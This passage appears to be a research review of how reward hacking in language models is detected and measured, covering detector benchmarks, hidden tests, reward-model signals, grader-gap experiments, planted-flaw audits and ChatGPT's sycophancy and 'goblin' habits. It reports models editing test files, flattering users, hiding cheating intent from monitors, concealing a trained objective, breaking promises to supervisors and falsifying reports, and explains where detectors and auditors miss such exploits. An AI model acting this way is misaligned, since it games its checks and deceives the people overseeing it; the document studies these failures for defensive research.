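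The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had a similar AUROC to the leaders, but its provider withdrew it before the tests were complete.

The four stronger detectors judged 98–100% of the tampering items and 91–95% of the style items correctly. The claim predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small. It also provides little evidence about gibberish, because the benchmark has no category for degenerate text. All the tampering items came from one dataset of arithmetic puzzles, in which a model could earn the reward by rewriting the test file. Quan and colleagues labelled a response as a hack if a particular line of checking code had disappeared from that file. A simple program can detect that a line is missing, so near-perfect scores on these items are not surprising.

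The same four detectors did much worse on MALT and TRACE, two datasets of AI agents that use tools over many steps. Their accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower there than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these records differ from the others in length, task and format, so the comparison can't identify the cause. In a separate test, they had one model pick out suspicious excerpts for Qwen 3.5 Flash to judge. Qwen's AUROC was 0.958 when it chose its own excerpts but 0.879 when the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose them, which suggests that even a good judge does worse when it isn't shown the relevant evidence. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, also found that reviewers missed less direct exploits more often than blatant ones.

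### Judges compared with hidden tests

Another way to detect cheating in programming is to run the program on tests that its author never saw. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared this method with language-model judges in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard problems and let them read and edit the test files. For each problem, they held back 30% of the tests, up to ten. A program that merely stored the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

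The judges read the problem and the finished program. On clearly specified problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors that the researchers could find. GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program that contained an adjustable setting. But the dataset held only 12 examples of reward hacking, too few to rank the better judges or rule out that they miss a substantial share of hacks.

On the clearly specified problems, the hidden tests caught every program that cheated blatantly by storing answers. They worked less well against what Gabor and colleagues call *heuristic solutions*, which use a structured method that suits the tests but doesn't solve the general problem. Such a program might solve small cases correctly and return 0 for every large one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the clearly specified problems and stored answers for 2.1%.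 Three of the heuristic solutions passed every visible and hidden test because both sets came from the same pool and had the same gaps. The hidden tests also failed a few honest attempts that missed an unusual case.

Gabor and colleagues don't count heuristic solutions as outright reward hacking, since some are the best attempt an agent could make. These solutions are hard to police partly because it's unclear which ones are hacks. A reviewer can reject a stored answer for breaking an obvious rule, but has to understand the problem to see that a heuristic solution is incomplete.

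### What the style-gaming scores measure

One style-gaming task in RH-Detect is to write a recommendation letter whose score depends partly on how often positive words appear. The hack is a letter stuffed with superlatives. The task states the scoring rule, and the detector receives the task along with the letter, so it only has to judge whether the letter was written to raise the positive-word count.

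A chatbot's transcript seldom contains such a clue. The user who asked about cooked rice did not mention that the reward model gave higher scores for numbered lists, agreement and length. Without that information, a detector has only a friendly, well-organized answer to evaluate.

The tasks that name their metric come from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, for which GPT-4o was told to write hacks. The remaining style items are answers to literary questions by Claude Sonnet 4, which was also told to hack. Their clean counterparts were ordinary helpful answers to different questions. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that when hacks and clean responses are not paired, detectors may pick up differences of style unrelated to hacking. RH-Detect does not test how much the stated metric helps the detectors, which researchers could do by deleting it from the tasks and running the detectors again.

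The 5,021 items in the main set include no sycophancy, so the high scores on that set don't show that sycophancy is easy to detect. It appears only in a separate set of multiple-choice questions, even though Wang and colleagues place it, along with wordiness, in the most common class of reward hacking. Quan and colleagues report only one detector's performance on the multiple-choice set without extra training. That detector, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.587, barely above chance. This is weak evidence that sycophancy is hard to detect, because the set also covers other behaviours and the detector was small.

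The style-gaming result shows that language models can detect padding when they are told what the padding was for. This helps a developer who has already measured a reward model's biases and can describe them to the detector. It offers much less protection against a bias that nobody has noticed.

### False alarms when exploits are rare

On RH-Detect, Qwen 3.5 Flash wrongly flagged 3.5% of clean responses, and its overall accuracy implies that it caught about 90% of the hacks. Hacks make up about half of RH-Detect, but they may be far less common in real use. If they are, the same error rates would make a larger share of its alarms false.

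Suppose that a model writes 10,000 answers and that 1% of them are exploits. The detector flags 90 of the 100 exploits and about 347 of the 9,900 clean answers. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.01\times0.90}{0.01\times0.90+0.99\times0.035}\approx0.21$$

Nearly four in five alarms are therefore false. For at least half to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of clean answers while still catching 90% of the exploits. Raising the cutoff would reduce false alarms but let more exploits through.

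Long tool-use records make the problem worse. On MALT and TRACE, the published figures imply that the same detector caught about 70% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 9–10% of the clean records. If 100 of 10,000 records contained hacks, it would correctly flag about 70 and wrongly flag about 940, so only about 7% of the flagged records would contain hacks.

A check for nonsense tokens raises few false alarms, because clean answers almost never contain them. A reviewer can also confirm an alarm about gibberish at a glance, while an alarm about a plausible answer takes knowledge or time to check. For plausible answers, the reviewer still has to tell exploits from good answers, which the detector was supposed to do.

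False alarms are much less of a problem once an exploit has spread. If 80% of the 10,000 answers are exploits and the detector still catches 90% of them, it raises 7,200 correct alarms and 70 false ones. The total number of alarms is then enough to show that something has changed. False alarms matter most when an exploit is just emerging or when a policy uses it only on a few susceptible users.

### Signals inside the reward model

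A reward model converts a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. Two answers can have the same score but very different representations, so the representation may reveal an exploit that the score doesn't.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, trained a reward model to discard information that does not help it predict human preferences. In its compressed representation, exploitative answers tended to lie far from the answers of the reference model. The researchers turned this observation into a warning signal, the *cluster separation index*. They sort the policy's answers into clusters of similar representations and find the centre of each cluster. They then measure the distance from each centre to the nearest reference answer, multiply it by the number of answers in the cluster, and add up the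 results:

$$\mathrm{CSI}=\sum_i |C_i|\,d_i$$

The index multiplies the number of answers in each cluster, |C_i|, by the cluster's distance from the nearest reference answer, d_i, and adds up the results. Suppose 90 answers form a cluster at distance 0.1, and 10 form another at distance 8. The index is 9 + 80 = 89, nearly all of it from the ten distant answers. In one training run against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high.

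Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with the share of answers that are statistical outliers. They measured how far each answer was from the reference model's average, adjusting for how much reference answers normally vary in each direction. They counted an answer as an outlier if fewer than 1% of reference answers should be that far away. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked answers appeared as outliers. The method depends on the compressed representation, because outliers in an ordinary reward model did not reliably indicate hacking.

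In both papers, GPT-4 decided which answers counted as hacked, using a list of known patterns such as excessive caution, straying from the request and repetitive text. An overcautious refusal can be fluent, so these signals are not limited to gibberish. But both signals measure distance from reference answers, so they can miss features those answers already have, much as a probability filter does. If training raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 80%, each one may still be close to flattery that the reference model wrote, and neither signal would have to rise much.

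In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, called the Auditor, against a language model called the Hacker. The Hacker learns to write answers that score well with a fixed reward model and escape detection. The Auditor uses the reward model's representation of an answer to estimate the probability that the answer is genuinely good.

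Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may really be good, so the Auditor needs a way to pick out likely exploits to learn from. Beigi and colleagues rank the answers by

$$S=(1-C)\,G$$

where G is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds that of the answer people preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. It is zero if the Hacker's answer scores no higher than the preferred one. C measures direction. It is close to 1 if the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same way as the preferred answer does. A high value of S therefore marks an answer that beats the preferred one for apparently different reasons.

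The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups nearly the same, averaging 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits. GPT-4, using only the text, separated them much better, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. The Auditor, which used the representation, separated them further, with averages of 0.89 and 0.21.

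Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor during reinforcement learning to cut the reward of suspicious answers. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| | Sycophancy rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 tokens |
| After reinforcement learning with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens |

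The Auditor removed most of the increase in both exploits, while helpfulness ratings hardly changed and summaries matched their reference texts slightly better. These are the best results so far for detecting and suppressing plausible exploits, and they are evidence that such exploits can be detected.

The Auditor's accuracy is harder to determine. On sycophancy, its false-alarm rate was 6.8% and its miss rate was 8.6%. On length, the rates were 4.4% and 6.8%. Yet its average AUROC across sycophancy, length and cheating on code tests was only 0.82. Error rates this low would imply an AUROC of at least 0.85 on the same answers, so the Auditor must have done worse on some test sets than on others.

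The Auditor could also detect some exploits it had not trained on. When trained on either sycophancy or length, it detected the other with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on code tests was much weaker, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62.

Beigi and colleagues say the method may miss failures that follow the direction of human preference and failures that come from flaws in the preference data. Flattery that labelers enjoy is both. The sycophancy test mostly avoided this problem because it checked whether a model kept to a correct answer when the user disagreed, which gave the researchers a factual standard. They would not have that standard when testing for flattery that makes no false claim.

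### Exploits that never reach a benchmark

A detection benchmark can contain only exploits that someone has already recognized or thought to create. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues examined 27 cases by hand, mostly ones that a judge or another automatic check had flagged. They spot-checked some of the other programs and assumed the rest were clean. An exploit that fooled every judge and passed every test would most likely count as an honest solution, so missing it would not lower the judges' scores. The three heuristic solutions that passed all the tests were found only because GPT-5 had flagged them as suspicious.

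Suppose training produces 500 blatant exploits and 500 subtle ones. Researchers recognize 90% of the blatant exploits and 10% of the subtle ones, so their benchmark contains 450 blatant and 50 subtle exploits. If a detector catches 95% of blatant exploits and 30% of subtle ones, it scores 88.5% on the benchmark but would catch only 62.5% of all 1,000 exploits. The real gap could be wider, because the subtle exploits that researchers recognize are probably also easier for a detector to catch.

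Tests on known exploits may also underestimate a detector. AI critics have found planted bugs that human reviewers missed, so a detector might likewise notice exploits that people overlook. If it correctly flags an answer that researchers consider clean, the benchmark counts a false alarm.

Some detection methods need examples of known exploits. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. It splits this reward into separate features and looks for those that contribute unusually heavily to a small set of known hacks. These features can show how a known exploit earns its reward, and they detect further hacks with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a simple cutoff on the reward.

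Researchers who make exploits on purpose can label them reliably, but a detector trained on those exploits may not catch others. Quan and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen detector on five of RH-Detect's six sources and tested it on the sixth, holding out each source in turn. Its AUROC rose on five of the six held-out sources but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks. After training on the multiple-choice questions, the detector scored 0.999 on new questions of that type and 0.492 on free-form responses, which is no better than guessing.

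Collections of known exploits are also biased towards gibberish, because it is easier to recognise than a plausible exploit. Almost anyone who sees gibberish will report it, so a collection can include most of the gibberish people encounter, but only the plausible exploits that somebody saw through. Correcting for this bias requires a measurement that does not start from a list of exploits, such as a test that changes a model's beliefs and checks whether its behaviour changes too.

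## Measurements that do not depend on recognizing an exploit

A falling rate of visible cheating is hard to interpret, because a model can lower it by cheating less or by cheating in ways that are harder to spot. The newest figures come from a public set of safety benchmarks that Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched on 1 December 2026. On its 25-scenario reward-hacking benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports much higher rates for two other recent models, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan's own announcement gives only a range, 0.7% to 9.5%, for five models from OpenAI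 and Anthropic.

The benchmark can count only behaviour that its scoring rules classify as cheating. Gray Swan describes cheating as exploiting a weakness in the objective or the evaluation criteria to get a good result without completing the task. That description fits an agent that passes a check while skipping the work better than it fits a padded or flattering chat answer, because the chat model has still answered the question, if badly.

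The visible rate is the share of attempts that contain an exploit, multiplied by the share of those exploits that the scoring recognizes. Suppose 10% of an older model's attempts contain an exploit and the scoring recognizes 80% of those exploits, for a visible rate of 8%. If its successor has a visible rate of 0.8%, exploits may have fallen to 1% of attempts with recognition still at 80%, or they may still occur in 10% of attempts with recognition down to 8%.

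Some evidence makes the second explanation worth taking seriously. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalizing a model for planning to cheat in its written reasoning did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the model to hide its intent. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, concludes that more capable models hack rewards in more sophisticated ways.

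The low scores may still be accurate, and a gap as wide as 0.8% versus 62.8% very likely reflects a real difference in blatant cheating. But the gap is weak evidence about exploits that the scoring would miss in any model. Even a 0.8% rate can matter in practice, since an agent with 100 independent opportunities to cheat in a day would have a 55% chance of doing so at least once.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

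In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published a method that needs no list of exploits. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measures *reward-seeking*, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's outputs. A model that follows the grader behaves differently from one that follows the developer only when the models believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants.

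The simplest way to create that belief would be to state it in the prompt, but capable models may recognize the statement as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, recognized a conflict between the grader's preferences and the user's as a test, and wrote code in the user's style. In another case, a model followed the users' preferences because it reasoned that graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the belief through training, with a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. They first describe a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers Python list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list, to for-loops, which take several lines. A language model extracts facts from this description and expands them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The researchers then train the model under study to predict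 their text. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, because otherwise the model under study might simply imitate that behavior.

An early version of the method, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then trained it on documents in which EU law required list comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership endorsed EU law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to serve users might adopt the grader's style because it infers that users like it too.

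The final version sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and a second copy learns the reverse. Both copies then solve the same programming problems. The *grader gap* is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

where R is the share of solutions with a feature f, here comprehensions. In the first term the grader G prefers f and the other party D prefers its opposite, and in the second term they swap. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its solutions and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed users would have a negative gap. For most comparisons the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

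The researchers chose three features with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways to handle errors. They pitted the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". The law served as a control because it has no natural place in a model's training. They also paired the other parties with one another. If a model had merely become better at absorbing documents, the gaps in these pairings should grow as well.

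### Results for known reward hackers and for o3

Højmark and colleagues tested the method by training three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. That explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a change in the gap is more informative than the sign of any single gap.

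A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the test files. This training raised the average grader gap on comprehensions from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had taken to reward hacking more strongly. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest something broader than a habit of editing tests.

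The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that trained for capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of feature, pair of parties and direction, then averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. From the early to the late checkpoints, the gap grew whenever the grader was one of the parties and changed comparatively little when it wasn't. The rise was clear on short Python problems but mixed on a set of longer, more realistic exercises.

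Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a particular editing tool, even though it needs the tool to finish the task. One set of documents describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

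| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Documents saying that the grader rewarded finishing therefore hardly changed its behaviour, and nearly all the effect came from the opposite documents, which made it keep its promise. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. A second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

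These results come from one training run of one family of models and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers revised their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so a gap of zero in a new model could mean either that the model is not reward-seeking or that the documents failed to change its beliefs. One party's documents may also have been more convincing than another's. That could distort the size of a gap, though the researchers argue it cannot explain the change between checkpoints. They did not broadly check whether the extra training had changed the models in other ways, and they doubt the method will keep working on models that can tell when someone has edited their beliefs.

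### A disposition without a count of exploits

A large grader gap is evidence that a model is disposed to do what it believes the grader rewards, even when it believes its developers want the opposite. Something as harmless as quotation marks can reveal this disposition, so nobody has to recognize an exploit. But the gap doesn't show which exploits the model has found, how often it uses them, or whether a reviewer would notice them.

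A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), explains that neither reward-seeking nor reward hacking implies the other. A model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeker may behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

Habit is the more important possibility for flattery and padding. A model that compliments every user because training reinforced compliments could have no grader gap, but one that flatters because it expects a grader to like flattery should stop when it learns otherwise. The published experiments don't show which describes today's chatbots, because they mostly tested programming, along with the task about falsifying reports, rather than everyday conversation. Højmark and colleagues note that a model trained on human feedback for chat might be most aware of rewards in conversation.

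They also suggest running the test repeatedly during training. A sudden rise in the grader gap could indicate that the grader is rewarding something the model perceives as unintended, before anyone has identified it. They have not yet tested this use.

### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

Researchers can also plant a flaw in a model and ask people to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know what the flaw is, they can count how often people miss it as well as how often they find it, which is impossible with exploits nobody has recognized.

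Anthropic ran such an audit in 2025 on a model it had trained to exploit biases in reward models. As Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, the developers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed reward-model biases, such as higher scores for chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places or a film recommendation at the end of an answer. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, holding a few back. If the model exploited the held-back biases too, it had learned to pursue whatever it had been taught would score well with reward models, not just the specific behaviors it was trained to produce.

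The last step was to make the model conceal this objective. One of the biases in the documents was an extremely low score for any answer admitting that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour, so the model could earn reward by keeping quiet about them. Anyone who read the answers could still see the chocolate and the film recommendations, but auditors had to work out their common cause.

Three of the four auditing teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. In the original study, the model also revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when made to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when made to continue a text about "the assistant". Both methods failed almost completely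 on the replication, an open Llama model with stronger training against confession. In that model, the researchers found an internal signal that became active when the model exploited a bias, but they did not test whether the signal would have led auditors to the objective.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same challenge to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were crucial, and an outsider who can only chat with a model has neither. Bricken and colleagues developed and tested the agents on the same challenge, so these rates may overstate how well the agents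 would do on other models.

*AuditBench* broadened the test to 56 versions of Llama, covering 14 planted behaviours. An AI agent questioned each model, then submitted up to ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

Two of the planted behaviours are forms of sycophancy. The agent reliably identified models that always flattered the user, but it identified models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, or in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of conversations generated by another auditing program. Flattery appears in ordinary answers, but the auditor can notice deference only by saying something wrong and checking whether the model corrects it. A third behaviour was writing programs that merely stored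 the expected test results. One tool pointed the agent towards programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

The flattery result is evidence against the simple claim that plausible exploits escape detection. Flattery that looks normal in one answer can become obvious to an investigator who questions the model at length. But this investigator knew the model had a planted behaviour and only had to identify it. Someone auditing an ordinary chatbot would also have to decide whether the flattery was a flaw.

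Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours from narrow, deliberate training may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually in normal training.

Human judgment still helped in a more recent audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including three they had trained to openly sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly, but the agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Open sabotage should be easier to recognize than a subtle exploit, so an automated audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw.

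### Training on a weak judge when the truth is known

Planted behaviours show what auditors can find, but not which exploits ordinary training would produce. To study that, researchers can train a model on rewards from a weak judge and score its outputs with a more reliable check that is not used in training. The weak judge might be a short set of tests, a hurried person or a small language model.

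Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 500 right, both before and after training. Before training, the weak judge accepts 450 of the right answers and 150 of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is 60%. After training, it accepts the same number of right answers but 300 of the wrong ones, so its approval rate is 75%. The extra 15 points come entirely from wrong answers. Researchers can measure this without knowing what made those answers convincing.

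The experiments by Wen and colleagues had this structure, as did the 2025 rerun by Chandna and colleagues, which gave the policy and the reward model the whole story. In the rerun, accuracy against the answer key rose along with the reward, so the policy was learning the task and not just how to persuade its judge.

EleutherAI's coding experiments also followed this design, but the researchers could not produce high rates of hacking in any training run they could feasibly study. They thought that prompting the models to look for exploits would be too unlike realistic training. A policy therefore won't necessarily exploit a weak judge.

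The gap between the weak check and the strong one can also widen for reasons other than exploits, such as the genuine but buggy attempts in those runs, so researchers still need to read some of the cases where the two checks disagree. A stronger check may also add little. In EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues saw only a minimal improvement when they added hidden tests to a language-model judge.

The greatest limitation is the need for ground truth. People can establish it for arithmetic, reading questions and many programs. This is much harder for an answer that contains no false statements but flatters the user or is twice as long as it should be, because it is difficult to find a judge better than the training labels.

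### What each design can establish

The three designs differ in how they treat the exploit in the plausible rice answer from the first section. The answer flatters the user, adds a numbered list and wrongly says that reheating makes the rice safe.

| Design | What it could show about the rice answer | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Changing beliefs about the grader | Whether the model would stop agreeing with users if it believed that the grader disliked it | Whether the answer is wrong, or how often such answers occur |
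| Planting a flaw | How often auditors discover a model's tendency to agree with mistaken users | Whether normal training would create that tendency |
| Weak judge with known truth | Whether training makes the judge accept more false answers about food safety | Whether the flattery and the list did any harm of their own |

Only the weak-judge design measures exploits that arise during training, and only the planted-flaw design lets researchers measure how often auditors miss flaws. Combining the two would test the main claim more directly than either does alone. Researchers could train policies on a weak judge, use the known correct answers to collect both degenerate and plausible wrong answers, and mix them with correct ones. Reviewers would then check them all under the same time limit, without knowing which were which. If plausible exploits are harder to catch, reviewers should miss a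 larger share of them than of the degenerate ones. Researchers could use the answer key to identify even the exploits that every reviewer had accepted.

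## Cases from deployed chatbots

OpenAI has published accounts of two habits that ChatGPT picked up in training and kept through release checks. In November 2026 it reported another fault in two models on the day it released them. These cases involve the checks a developer actually relies on, which experiments can only imitate. But nearly all the information comes from OpenAI, and outsiders can't inspect the rewards or test results, which weakens the cases as evidence.

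### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes an exchange in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. The affirmations were fluent and did what the user asked, so a filter for broken text would have passed them, although anyone else reading the conversation could see the danger.

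OpenAI's short post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found this explanation thin. He much preferred OpenAI's longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI explains that it trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

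A change in the weights alone can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 points below a plain one on the primary signal and 0.5 points above it on user ratings. With 80% of the weight on the primary signal and 20% on user ratings, the flattering answer is 0.14 points behind overall. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, it leads by 0.02 points and training starts to favour it, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

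OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The post-mortem gives no results for the same update without the user-rating signal, so it is plausible but unproven that user ratings played a role.

Before release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
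|---|---|---|
| Tests on fixed datasets | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

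None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had put it on the testers' list, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. The company was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made that work part of its release process.

Another weakness of the user trial was that it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward, so the trial was likely to share that signal's errors. The raters had also written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters are most biased in this situation, though one case can't confirm that.

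The expert testers came closest to catching the problem, but they had only an impression that something was wrong. Strings of nonsense would have given them clearer evidence. The results from the datasets and the trial were favourable, and OpenAI released the update because trial users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it, but users soon complained. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before a conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came between three and four days after the rollout began,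 and the full repair after about five.

Scale is one likely reason the public objected so quickly to a model that trial users had liked. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. If one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to complain, a trial with 5,000 users would produce half a complaint on average, while 500 million users would produce 50,000. Repetition may be another reason, since a compliment that pleases someone at first may become annoying after many answers. OpenAI admits that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

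OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even when user trials looked good. The rollback returned ChatGPT to a less flattering version, but that version may still have been sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues had found sycophancy in chatbots from three companies in 2023.

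### Creature metaphors in GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

A much less harmful habit took OpenAI far longer to explain. From GPT-5.1 onwards, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality that acted as a playful, enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI meant the signal to encourage that style in training, but it also gave particularly high scores to metaphors with creatures in them.

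A single "little goblin" in an answer looked harmless or even charming, and only a count across many answers revealed the habit. No falling test score or sudden jump in a training curve pointed to the problem.

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. The check included "goblin" and "gremlin" partly by luck, because a safety researcher had come across a few of them and asked for the words to be added. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

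OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 answers out of 100,000 before the launch, the increase would have brought it to 11. A reviewer who read 1,000 of the later answers would have had about a 90% chance of never seeing the word.

The increase did not look alarming, and OpenAI only found the connection to Nerdy after GPT-5.4, when staff and users noticed many more mentions of creatures. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. By those figures, goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

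Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, so this concentration doesn't by itself show that the reward was responsible. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers to the same tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". If the words had not affected the reward, that share should have been around half. OpenAI does not report how large the advantage was or how many datasets it examined, but the result supports its explanation.

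The habit also spread beyond the setting where it earned a reward. During training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which some highly rewarded answers contained creatures, developers reused such answers as examples for models to imitate, and the models then mentioned creatures more often. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

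In March 2026, OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed the creature words as soon as they tried the model in Codex.

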